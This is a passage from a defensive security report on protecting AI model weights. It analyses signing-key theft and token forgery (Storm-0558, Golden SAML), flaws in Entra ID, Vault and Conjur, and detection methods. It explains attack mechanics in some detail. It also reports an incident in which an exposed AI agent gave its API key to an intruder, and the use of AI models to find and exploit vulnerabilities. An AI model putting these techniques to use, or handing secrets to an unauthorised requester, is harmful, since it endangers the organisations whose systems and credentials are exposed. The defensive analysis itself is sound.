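Here is how this works in RSA, a common signature scheme, with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The identity service wants to sign a token for Alice whose hash is 4. It calculates 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the mail service calculates 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. That matches the hash, so the signature is valid.

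Suppose a thief learns that the private key is 7 and writes a token for Alice's director, with a hash of 9. Dividing 9^7 by 33 leaves a remainder of 15, so the thief attaches 15 as the signature. The mail service calculates 15^3 = 3,375 and divides it by 33. The remainder is 9, which matches the hash, so the service accepts the token. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, but the check is the same.

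The identity service checks a password and second factor only before it issues a token, so a thief who forges tokens with a stolen signing key never has to log in or contact the identity service. This is a side effect of an efficient design that lets a service check millions of tokens without querying the identity service about each one.

### A consumer key from 2016

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. It planned to retire the key in March 2021, but difficulties in strengthening the consumer system delayed this.

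The consumer identity system was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced its keys by hand at long intervals. Microsoft had automated this key rotation in its newer system for businesses and governments, and intended to do the same for consumers. In 2021 a manual rotation led to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

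Rotating a signing key protects against a thief only if services also stop accepting the old key. By 2023 Microsoft's identity system was no longer supposed to sign new tokens with the 2016 key, but other services still accepted tokens signed with it.

Even so, a consumer key should not have opened a government mailbox, because consumer and enterprise accounts had separate keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the separation failed. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing both sets of public keys in one list for applications that served both kinds of customer. Microsoft told developers in its documentation to check that the key matched the account type, but the software library it supplied checked only the signature.

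The mail system switched to the common list in 2022. Its developers assumed the library did all the necessary checks, so they didn't add their own. From then on, the system would accept a consumer signature on a request for enterprise email.

Retiring the key on schedule in 2021 would have made it useless before the mail system had this flaw. Without the flaw, the thief could have read consumer mailboxes but not the State Department's. According to the Board, Microsoft doesn't know when the group learned that the key worked on both kinds of mailbox, but suspects the group found out by trial and error.

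### The victims

Storm-0558 read mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The organisations included the State and Commerce departments, three think tanks, four foreign government bodies and four educational institutions. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. Some of its targets there were preparing for Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing in June 2023.

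The key would have opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, but Microsoft believes the group limited its use of the key to reduce the risk of detection. In July 2023, the cloud security company Wiz pointed out that the group could also have forged tokens for other applications that trusted the key, including some from other companies. Microsoft told the Board it was confident, from its logs, that the group had used the key only for email.

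### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, the department's security team saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day it received several alerts from a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records when a program opens messages, and compared this activity with each program's usual pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the access could have been innocent this time too, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft.

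The department had this log only because it paid for a more expensive licence. Few, if any, other victims did, and few organisations that had the log analysed it closely. Microsoft could turn on the extra logging for other victims but couldn't recover records it had never collected. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had accessed its data on 21 June, but logs later showed that the date was 6 June.

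Because the tokens were valid, Microsoft at first assumed that the group had compromised a device or stolen someone's credentials. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, to look for stolen tokens. Microsoft realised only on 26 June that its identity system had never issued the tokens.

Between 24 June and 3 July, Microsoft revoked the key, cleared related cached data from other systems, fixed the mail flaw and replaced other signing keys. The group almost immediately began phishing to regain access to the same mailboxes, which suggests the forged tokens had been its only way in. It also tried to sign more tokens with the revoked key. No legitimate system still used that key, so each attempt helped Microsoft identify the group's activity.

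### How the group got the key

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including that an insider copied it when Microsoft created it and that an attacker used a quantum computer. Microsoft assigned a team to each hypothesis but had not proven any of them when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published a possible explanation for the theft of the key. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. According to Microsoft, a software error left the key in the dump, staff moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, and Storm-0558 then compromised the account of an engineer who had access to the dump. Microsoft called this the most probable route but had no logs showing the theft, because it had not kept them long enough.

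Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but corrected the public article only on 12 March 2024. In the correction, Microsoft also revised its explanation of the software error, saying that it affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft still thought it most likely that an operational mistake let the key out and that the group found it through the engineer's account.

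Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and this part of the account is better supported. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. The group captured a token from the engineer and looked for documents about identity systems. The break-in gave the group a plausible opportunity to steal the key, but no direct evidence connects it to the theft.

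According to the Board, industry researchers link the group to Operation Aurora, the 2009 attacks on Google and other companies in which the intruders looked for login source code and the location of signing keys. They also link it to a 2011 theft from RSA Security of secret keys used to generate login codes for tens of millions of people.

Microsoft hasn't identified how the group stole the key, so it can't be sure it has closed that route. The Board also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys.

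### The Board's criticism

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised the company for stopping key rotation, failing to detect the theft on its own and leaving a known error uncorrected for months.

The Board's comparison with other cloud companies is the strongest support for its verdict. After Operation Aurora, Google redesigned its identity system to use stateful tokens wherever possible. The system records each token in a database when issuing it, and a service can check the database before accepting the token. A forged token fails this check even if its signature is valid, because the database has no record of it. The method requires an extra lookup, and the Board notes that it doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins.

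Amazon's main cloud system instead gives each user or role a separate secret and derives narrowly limited keys from it to sign individual requests. A thief who steals one of these keys gains far less access than one who steals the master signing key of a token system.

The Board also recommended replacing keys automatically (perhaps monthly), limiting each key to one customer, and making all services use the same code to check tokens. Some companies add a proprietary detail to their tokens, which exposes forgeries that lack it. A capable attacker might learn to copy the detail, but this extra check takes little effort to add.

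Another recommendation, binding tokens, would do less against the theft of a signing key. A bound token works only for a particular connection or for someone who holds a second secret, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere. But someone with the signing key can usually forge a new token bound to their own secret.

Each measure was already in use at one or more major cloud companies, so it is hard to argue that nobody could reasonably have prevented the attack on Microsoft.

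### Microsoft's reply and its reforms

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. TechTarget reports that he admitted the attack could have been prevented. He also argued that states that hack American systems should face consequences. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) describes him as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism of the company's practices.

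In November 2023 Microsoft announced a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative. SecurityWeek reported that the company promised to keep signing keys in hardware security modules and replace them automatically, with no human access. By September 2024 both the consumer system and Entra ID, the identity service for organisations, generated, stored and rotated their token-signing keys this way in Microsoft's public and US government clouds, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

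The software that requests signatures from these modules also needs protection. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported in April that the company had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which run inside TEEs, and was moving the Entra ID signing service too. The table shows Microsoft's later progress.

| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
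| Entra ID signing machines moved to TEEs | In progress | About 95% | – |
| Entra ID tokens that Microsoft's standard library checks | 90% | More than 94% | – |
| Isolation of credentials between internal environments | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Automatic detection rules | More than 200 added | More than 250 in total | More than 350 in total |

In November 2025, Microsoft also reported that stateful checks had "high coverage for critical tokens" and that many types of key had narrower scopes. The headline figures in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) don't cover signing keys. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the 2025 report's 28 objectives as at their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as showing significant progress.

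These changes address the main failures of 2023, but the percentages should be read with some caution. In 2023 a single application that checked tokens incorrectly was enough, so the remaining 6 percent of tokens could matter more than the rest. Microsoft also compiled all the figures itself. The Board had wanted the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to check cloud companies' practices every year and publish the results. The Board can no longer follow this up, because the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

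In December, NIST responded to an executive order on cloud companies' tokens and keys with a draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems*, the draft attributes recent incidents to a combination of weak key protection, excessive trust between systems and incomplete checks. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo advises companies to invalidate and destroy old keys after rotation, which would have made the 2016 key harmless.

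### False certificates from Comodo and DigiNotar

Certificate authorities had suffered similar attacks in 2011. In March an intruder used the account of an Italian reseller of Comodo, a large certificate authority, to obtain nine false certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo noticed within hours and revoked them. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one valid for all of Google's sites. Someone who controlled part of the network between a user and Google could present this certificate, pose as Google and read the user's email. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found about 300,000 internet addresses whose users had probably encountered the certificate, nearly all in Iran.

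DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. In late August an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. Chrome showed it because DigiNotar wasn't on the browser's built-in list of authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Browser makers then stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

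DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware security modules, and the intruder apparently never copied the keys. They used DigiNotar's own servers to request signatures from the modules. An AI company's internal certificate authority could fail in the same way and let an attacker impersonate the key management service. As with Chrome, a server that loads weights could accept only one specific certificate for that service. It would then reject a false certificate even if the authority's signature were genuine.

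### Forged SAML tokens in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, network management software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders chose a much smaller number for further attacks. From some of these customers, they stole the key that the customer's own login server used to sign SAML tokens. These tokens let an employee who has logged in at work use outside services, such as Microsoft's cloud, without another password. With the key, the intruders could forge a token for any employee and read that person's cloud email. The security company CyberArk had described this technique in 2017 and named it Golden SAML.

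Each of these keys opened only one organisation's accounts, whereas Storm-0558's key worked across Microsoft's customers. But the victims had to protect their own SAML keys, which were kept on servers that an intruder with administrator rights could search. They could detect a forgery by looking for logins in the cloud service's log that used tokens their own server had no record of issuing. An AI company that lets employees reach its cloud storage through its own login server has the same weakness and can make the same comparison.

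### Why a patch doesn't end a key theft

SharePoint is Microsoft software for sharing documents, and many organisations run it on their own servers. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in it to take over servers and steal their machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these keys to sign data that it sends to a visitor's browser and expects to receive back. The server trusts data with a valid signature, so an attacker with the keys can send data that makes the server run the attacker's code. Eye Security, the Dutch company that discovered the main wave of attacks, found roughly 400 compromised systems.

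Microsoft's updates fixed the flaws but did not change the machine keys, so an attacker who had already copied them could still produce valid signatures and get back into a fully updated server. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace the keys as well and restart the web server. Customers must replace the keys after updating, or an attacker can use the same flaws to steal the new ones.

Replacing a stolen key once may not invalidate it. The Microsoft login server that many SolarWinds victims used keeps both its current and previous signing keys valid during a rotation, so that employees don't lose access. After a theft, the administrator has to rotate twice in quick succession, because the first rotation leaves the stolen key valid as the previous one.

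Routine rotation also limits the damage from thefts that nobody has noticed. If a company replaces its key every 30 days and promptly rejects the old one, someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. If Storm-0558 did take Microsoft's key in 2021, the key still worked about two years after the theft. But 15 days is long enough to copy a model, so rotation mainly hinders a thief who saves a key for later or wants continuous access.

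Rotation is more effective for signing keys than for encryption keys. A service checks a signature each time someone presents a token, so the thief's tokens stop working once the service rejects the old key. But a new encryption key does not protect files that a thief has already copied.

### A forged token for a model checkpoint

Suppose an AI company saves a checkpoint, a copy of its model's current weights, every night during training. A testing program loads each checkpoint to measure the model's progress. The program runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The account has permission to read checkpoints from storage and to have the key management service unwrap their data keys.

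An attacker who has stolen the identity service's signing key forges two tokens in this account's name, one for each service. Both signatures are valid and the account has the necessary permissions, so the storage service returns the encrypted checkpoint and the key management service returns the data key that decrypts it. The account has no second factor, because a program has no phone or security key, and no employee notices a strange login on their own account. The account also routinely reads large files.

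The company's logs would show the following.

| Log | What it shows | Would it look normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The testing account read a checkpoint with a valid token | Yes, unless the time or amount is unusual |
| Key management service | The testing account had a data key unwrapped | Yes |
| Failed logins, new devices and password changes | Nothing | Yes |
| Permission changes | Nothing | Yes |
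| Tokens issued by the identity service | No record of the two tokens | Yes on its own, but no when compared with the storage log |
| Signing key named in each token | Possibly an old key, or one for another kind of account | No, unless the attacker has the current key |
| Network address and program making the request | Possibly an unfamiliar machine or program | No, unless the attacker works from the usual machine |
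| Outgoing traffic | Two terabytes leaving the company | No, unless the attacker spreads it over a long time |

Comparing issued tokens with accepted ones is the most specific test, because the attacker can't remove the discrepancy without altering one of the logs. It requires each token to have a unique number that both logs record. The logs must also be reliable. If services accept ten million tokens a day and the identity service fails to record one in a million, the test produces ten false alarms a day. Staff could investigate ten, but perhaps not a thousand.

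The test can miss a forgery if the attacker controls the identity service instead of copying its key. As at DigiNotar, the service would request the signature and might record the token as genuine. The hardware security module's count of signatures wouldn't reveal the forgery either, because it would match the number of tokens. The company would have to rely on the last two rows of the table.

Those rows resemble the evidence that exposed Storm-0558. CISA reconstructed the group's method, apart from the forgery itself, and concluded that the group could not have read mail without creating MailItemsAccessed records. Similarly, downloading a checkpoint through the storage service leaves a record there. The company can usefully check whether this program normally reads this much, at this hour, from this machine. A testing program's file access follows a more regular pattern than a diplomat's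 email use, so a rule like Big Yellow Taxi should work better for the program.

The company also needs to keep the logs long enough to show when an attack began. Microsoft kept some records for only 30 days, which left it unclear whether Storm-0558 had begun its attack before 15 May 2023. The Board recommends keeping records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years afterward.

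An alarm after the download comes too late to save the weights, but two measures could stop the attack earlier. With stateful tokens, storage would reject the forged token. If the key management service also required attestation, a forged token alone would not be enough to get the data key.

If the logs don't match, the company should consider a stolen key first, though a flaw in the code that checks tokens can also let someone impersonate an account without a stolen key. Revoking the signing key everywhere would stop further forgeries, but it would invalidate every genuine token signed with it. Programs across the company would have to authenticate again, and some training runs might fail. Microsoft stopped rotating its keys because of such an outage. A company that rotates its keys automatically every month has already found out which programs fail when a key changes, and can revoke a stolen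 key without first debating whether the disruption is justified.

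## Errors in the code that checks identity and releases secrets

Storm-0558's stolen key opened government mailboxes only because Microsoft's mail system skipped a check. In July 2025 a researcher found a skipped check that would have let him take over almost any organisation's Microsoft cloud accounts without a stolen key. In August a security company published flaws in two products that store other systems' secrets. As far as anyone knows, all of these were ordinary programming mistakes, unlike the code that Jia Tan hid in XZ Utils.

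### How often the code fails

*Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014), the review that RAND cites, covers 269 flaws that a public database listed as cryptographic between January 2011 and May 2014. Only 46 of them (17 percent) were in cryptographic libraries, which are code that experts write for other programmers to use. The other 223 were in applications that used a library wrongly or didn't encrypt at all.

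| What the flaw exposed | Flaws | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted data | 79 | Sending data without encryption (38) |
| Connections open to impersonation | 74 | Poor checks of certificates (42) |
| Keys or data open to guessing | 101 | Weak or obsolete algorithms (37) |
| Secrets open to side channels | 15 | Timing differences (10) |

The database lists faults in products, so it would miss many purely mathematical discoveries. Some of the flaws were partly mathematical, because programmers had chosen algorithms that cryptographers already knew to be weak, such as MD5, but the remedy was still to pick a better existing algorithm.

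Flaws in libraries are rarer but affect far more people. In February 2014 Apple disclosed that its certificate-checking code contained one duplicated line. The code was supposed to jump to the end if any step failed. The extra line made it jump every time, skipping the final signature check and returning the previous step's success result. For more than a year, someone who controlled a network could pose as a secure website to iPhones and Macs. A standard compiler warning about unreachable code would have revealed the mistake.

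Even in cryptographic libraries, many vulnerabilities have little to do with cryptography. *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024) examined all the widely used libraries and attributed 27.5 percent of their vulnerabilities to cryptographic design or implementation, and another 19.4 percent to side channels. In libraries written in C and C++, memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, caused or worsened 48.4 percent of vulnerabilities.

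OWASP (2025) collected test results on more than 2.8 million applications, not specifically ones that guard model weights. On average, 3.73 percent had a flaw in their permission checks and 3.80 percent had a cryptographic failure. OWASP warns that these results mostly cover what automated tools can test. Such tools are much less likely to find code that runs normally but gives the wrong person access.

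### One customer's token, another customer's data

Microsoft gives each organisation that uses Entra ID its own tenant, a separate directory of users, programs and permissions. Security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant also worked in other tenants. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), he traces the problem to an undocumented type of token that Microsoft used internally.

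When Exchange Online needs something from another Microsoft service on a user's behalf, it can use an Actor token. Entra ID signs this token to confirm that Exchange in a particular tenant may act for other people. Exchange then puts the Actor token inside a second token that names the user. The outer token is unsigned, so anyone who holds an Actor token can act as any user in that tenant for 24 hours.

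That is a lot of power even within one tenant, but it should not extend to others. The service that receives the two tokens has to check that they name the same tenant, and Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing Entra ID, did not do so.

| Claim in the request | Who vouched for it | What Azure AD Graph checked |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange in tenant A may act for other people | Entra ID, by signing the Actor token | The signature |
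| The user is an administrator in tenant B | Nobody | Whether that user existed |
| Both tokens belong to the same tenant | Nobody | Nothing |

Mollema found the gap while preparing conference talks. He changed the tenant named in the outer token, and the interface returned an error saying that the user didn't exist, although he had expected it to reject the token. When he supplied the internal number of an existing user, it returned the data. An attacker could look up the victim's tenant and, because Microsoft assigned user numbers in sequence, guess a valid one within minutes or hours.

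An attacker could then have impersonated a Global Administrator, who holds the most powerful role in a tenant and can create accounts, change login rules and grant themselves rights over anything the organisation keeps in Microsoft's cloud. Mollema tried the steps only in tenants he was allowed to use. He could not test Microsoft's separate national clouds. They have their own signing keys, so he thinks an attack from an ordinary tenant would probably have failed there, but one between two tenants in the same national cloud would probably have worked.

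The victim would have seen little evidence of an attack. Entra ID did not log the creation of Actor tokens, and Azure AD Graph did not log requests to read data. Changes usually left an entry in the audit log, but under the name of a real administrator. The only odd detail in the entry was the display name, which belonged to a Microsoft product such as Exchange. Defenders could search for this mismatch once they knew about it.

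Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August, Microsoft stopped customers from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface. It published what The Stack called a "bare-bones" notice, numbered CVE-2025-55241, on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September. According to Mollema, Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Microsoft may well have had better records than its customers, but an organisation has no way to check whether someone read its directory before July.

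For an AI company that keeps weights in Microsoft's cloud, the flaw would have had much the same effect as a stolen signing key. The attacker could have created an account with rights to the encrypted file and its master key, then requested both in the normal way. Rotating the signing key would not have helped, because Entra ID's signature was genuine. Comparing issued tokens with accepted ones would also have failed, because Exchange can create the outer token without contacting Entra ID. Releasing the data key only to an attested TEE might have stopped the theft, if a Global Administrator could not change that rule.

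### Fourteen flaws in Vault and Conjur

A large organisation has thousands of passwords, certificates and API keys, which let one program use another's services. Many organisations keep these secrets in a secrets manager, which gives each secret only to the people and programs with permission to use it. One secrets manager, HashiCorp Vault, can also hold encryption keys and use them on request, so it can serve as the key management service for model weights. Another, CyberArk Conjur, mainly serves programs rather than people.

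*Vault Fault* lists nine flaws in Vault and five in Conjur that the security company Cyata found over several weeks in 2025. The scores below use CVSS, a common severity scale that runs to 10.

| What the flaw allowed | Vault | Conjur | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding usernames, or guessing passwords and one-time codes | 5 | – | 3.7 to 6.5 |
| Skipping the second factor | 1 | – | 6.5 |
| Impersonating a machine or program | 1 | 2 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
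| Rising from administrator to root, the highest level | 1 | – | 7.2 |
| Running the attacker's code on the server | 1 | 1 | 8.6 and 9.1 |
| Reading files, or exploiting missing checks | – | 2 | 6.0 and 7.1 |

Cyata calls all 14 flaws high-severity, although only six score 7 or more, the threshold for "high" on the CVSS scale. But CVSS scores each flaw separately, and Cyata's attacks combined several of them.

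Many of the flaws in Vault arose because two parts of a login or permission check read the same text differently. For example, Vault limited wrong passwords but counted them separately for each exact spelling of the username, while the company directory that checked the password ignored capitals and surrounding spaces. An attacker could therefore get more guesses at the same account by changing the capitals or adding spaces. An 11-letter name can be capitalised in 2^11 = 2,048 ways. Cyata allowed for about 1,000 possible numbers of spaces before the name, 1,000 after it and five attempts per spelling, which gives about 10 billion guesses before the limit takes effect.

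At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker would need almost four months to try just 5 percent or so of the passwords that consist of eight random lower-case letters. The flaw therefore matters mainly for accounts with weak passwords.

A similar mismatch let an administrator become root. Vault rejected requests to assign the root policy only if they used its exact name. It later standardized capitals and spaces before applying the policies, so a name that differed from "root" only in capitals or spaces passed the check and was then treated as root.

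An attacker with root could then use Vault's logging system to write their own program to disk and have Vault load it as an extension. Cyata describes four routes to this kind of control, three in Vault and one in Conjur.

| Login method | What the attacker needed to begin with | How they got further |
|---|---|---|
| Vault, username and password | An administrator with a guessable password | Evaded the limits on passwords and codes, then became root |
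| Vault, company directory | The same, plus particular settings for the second factor | Evaded the password limit, skipped the second factor, then became root |
| Vault, certificate | The private key of one trusted certificate, and an administrator's identity to copy | Impersonated the administrator, then became root |
| Conjur, Amazon cloud identity | Network access to a Conjur server with this login turned on | Faked an identity, then made Conjur run their code |

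The Conjur attack is the most worrying because it needed no password or key. Conjur lets programs in Amazon's cloud log in by sending a signed request, which Conjur forwards to Amazon for confirmation. Amazon has confirmation servers in many regions, and Conjur took the region from the request without checking it properly. An attacker could therefore make Conjur forward the request to the attacker's own server, which would confirm any identity the attacker chose.

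Conjur also failed to distinguish between types of record. Cyata explains that it treated a policy (a set of rules that owns other records) as a program and let the attacker log in as that policy. The attacker could then create a record that Conjur wrongly treated as a template and executed.

The flaw that let root run code on Vault's server was nine years old. The certificate flaw was more than eight years old, and for the first seven it was a complete login bypass. Wilhelm (2020), of Google's Project Zero security team, examined Vault during that period and found two ways around its logins for Amazon's and Google's clouds. He concentrated on those logins, while Cyata examined Vault's core.

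CyberArk published fixes for the open-source version of Conjur on 15 July 2025, 53 days after Cyata's first report. Writing for CyberArk in *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security*, Beardmore (2025) said the company knew of no attacks using the flaws. HashiCorp (2025) fixed eight issues and gave advice on a ninth, low-risk issue that it had not yet fixed. Cyata, however, wrote that HashiCorp had patched all of them before publication.

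An attacker with full control of the Vault server that holds a model's master key could unwrap every data key. They would still need the encrypted file, but a company may well keep its storage passwords in Vault too. If a separate system controlled access to the file, the attacker would have to get past that system as well. The attacker could also do damage without stealing anything. Cyata found that deleting one file could make Vault's data permanently unreadable, even to its administrators, so a company without a safe copy of the master key could lose access to its own encrypted weights.

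### Failing open at METR

An identity check can break, for example because the identity service doesn't respond or a setting is missing. A program that fails closed then refuses every request until someone repairs the check, while one that fails open lets everyone in. In 2025 OWASP expanded its list of risks with a category that includes failing open.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed an example in August 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, with a web application that an AI tool had written much of. The researcher had deliberately put the application on the public internet behind a Google login, but a bug silently turned the login off. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the agents.

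The code flaw gave the attacker access to the server. The attacker then asked an agent for the API key it used to reach a model developer's service. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. Repairing the login would not have stopped this because the attacker no longer needed the server, so METR had to cancel the key.

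The key let its holder send requests to publicly available models. The incident involved no model weights, and METR believes the attacker accessed no sensitive information.

METR's normal defences were strong. A month earlier, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) had described a central login that accepts only FIDO2, a phishing-resistant standard, and restricts most services to approved devices. The personal server was outside that system. METR was also slow to notice the theft because its own tests use huge amounts of model output and often trigger errors about usage limits. The key had no spending limit, and METR was not paying a bill that might have revealed the theft.

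The same kind of bug could expose weights through a dashboard that an AI company's staff built to compare checkpoints. The dashboard would need a service account that can read the weights. If the dashboard's login failed open, a visitor could use that account's access without stealing or forging credentials, and the storage log would show the dashboard reading its usual files.

A key management service that fails closed refuses every request while the identity service is down, so no restarted server can load the model, and customers may lose service. Engineers trying to end an outage may be tempted to add an exception, but a few hours without service are clearly better than a permanent leak of the weights. A company can test that its system fails closed by turning off the identity service in a trial environment and checking that the key management service refuses to release a data key.

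### What AI models have found

Cyata's researchers read Vault's code by hand for weeks. AI models can now read code much faster, and several developers have published results. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially gave only to selected partners, on widely used software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the model different files and asked each copy to find a vulnerability. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug.

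Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had turned known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

There are several documented finds in cryptographic libraries and the code that checks certificates.

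| Software and date | What AI tools found | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, January 2026 | All 12 flaws in the release | Most were low-severity |
| OpenSSL, April 2026 | 5 of 7 flaws in the release | The finder's own count |
| wolfSSL, 2026 | A flaw that could let an attacker forge certificates | One flaw, now fixed |
| wolfSSL, 2026 | Repeated nonces with one cipher | Nobody had reproduced it by running the code |

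AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, made both OpenSSL claims. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes the company's account of the January release, and Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* gives the severities. AISLE (2026) claimed the five in April.

The forged-certificate flaw is the most relevant to model weights. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that billions of devices use wolfSSL. If the machines that load a model relied on a library with such a flaw, an attacker might be able to impersonate the key management service. The repeated-nonce flaw shows how hard it is to rate a finding. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43* records that the model and an outside security firm rated the flaw high, but the maintainer rated it medium. The flaw affects only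 connections that use ARIA, a South Korean cipher, which may explain the difference.

Confirmation rates are high but depend on what the reviewers measured. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. eWeek describes a later, larger count of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6 percent of these to be real but only 62.4 percent to be that severe. About 165 were therefore false alarms, and nearly 500 were real flaws that the model had rated too severely. Some of the reviewers worked for Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

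There is less evidence that models can find the sort of error that Mollema and Cyata found. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a testing tool can confirm them automatically. When Azure AD Graph returned another tenant's data, nothing crashed. To recognise the mistake, a model has to know which customer should have had access, and the code may not make that clear. The certificate flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL suggests that models can find some errors in authentication code, but no one has published a count of the errors they have found in permission checks in services like Entra ID or Vault.

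The models have also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST is considering for use after quantum computers arrive. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours of work for about $100,000, after experts had missed it in two years of review.

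A second attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previously known method against a version of AES shortened from 10 rounds to 7. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Neither result affects software in use. The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to check it.

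### Who gains more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end, as they did from earlier automatic testing tools, but warn that the transition may be tumultuous. Developers can use a model to check code before they release it, and one repair removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. They can also search private code that outsiders can't read. An AI company has particular reason to check the software that releases its data keys.

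Attackers can move faster than defenders because they need only one flaw that works and don't have to write a report or persuade a maintainer. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Engineers at Anthropic without security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn what it fixed, then attack systems that don't have it yet.

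Different people may also find the same flaw separately. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits people from the University of Illinois, AISLE and Nvidia with finding a memory error in certificate checking, which OpenSSL disclosed in June 2026. They may have worked together, but if they found it separately, an attacker with a similar tool might have found it too.

Criminals are already using such tools. In May 2026, METR faced a second group, which relied heavily on AI agents to scan its public services for flaws and try stolen passwords. One of those services had a flaw that exposed unpublished data. The attackers briefly tested that service but apparently missed the flaw, which an independent researcher later reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker with a better model could do.

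How soon customers are protected from a flaw depends largely on who has to install the repair. Microsoft fixed Entra ID for all its customers in three days because it runs the service itself. wolfSSL takes an average of 36 hours to fix a reported flaw, but each manufacturer must then update its own devices. Vault customers who run their own servers also have to update them. Delaying ordinary updates to a key management service would have avoided the XZ backdoor, but the delay becomes riskier as attackers get faster at exploiting the flaws that repairs reveal.

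A company can look for some of these errors without an advanced model. Mollema found the Entra ID flaw by changing one field in a request and seeing whether the service still accepted it. The team that runs a storage or key management service can automate the same test by taking a valid request for a checkpoint, changing the customer, account type, expiry time or spelling of the name, and confirming that the service rejects every version it should. Running the test after each software update would also catch checks that the update broke.

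## Reading and altering encrypted memory: TEE.fail and DDRop

The flaws in Entra ID and Vault could have let an attacker request a model's data key under someone else's identity. A company can make this harder by releasing the key only to a TEE whose attestation proves what software it is running. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that undermine this proof. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, and needs at most $1,000 of equipment.

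### Why developers want TEEs for weights

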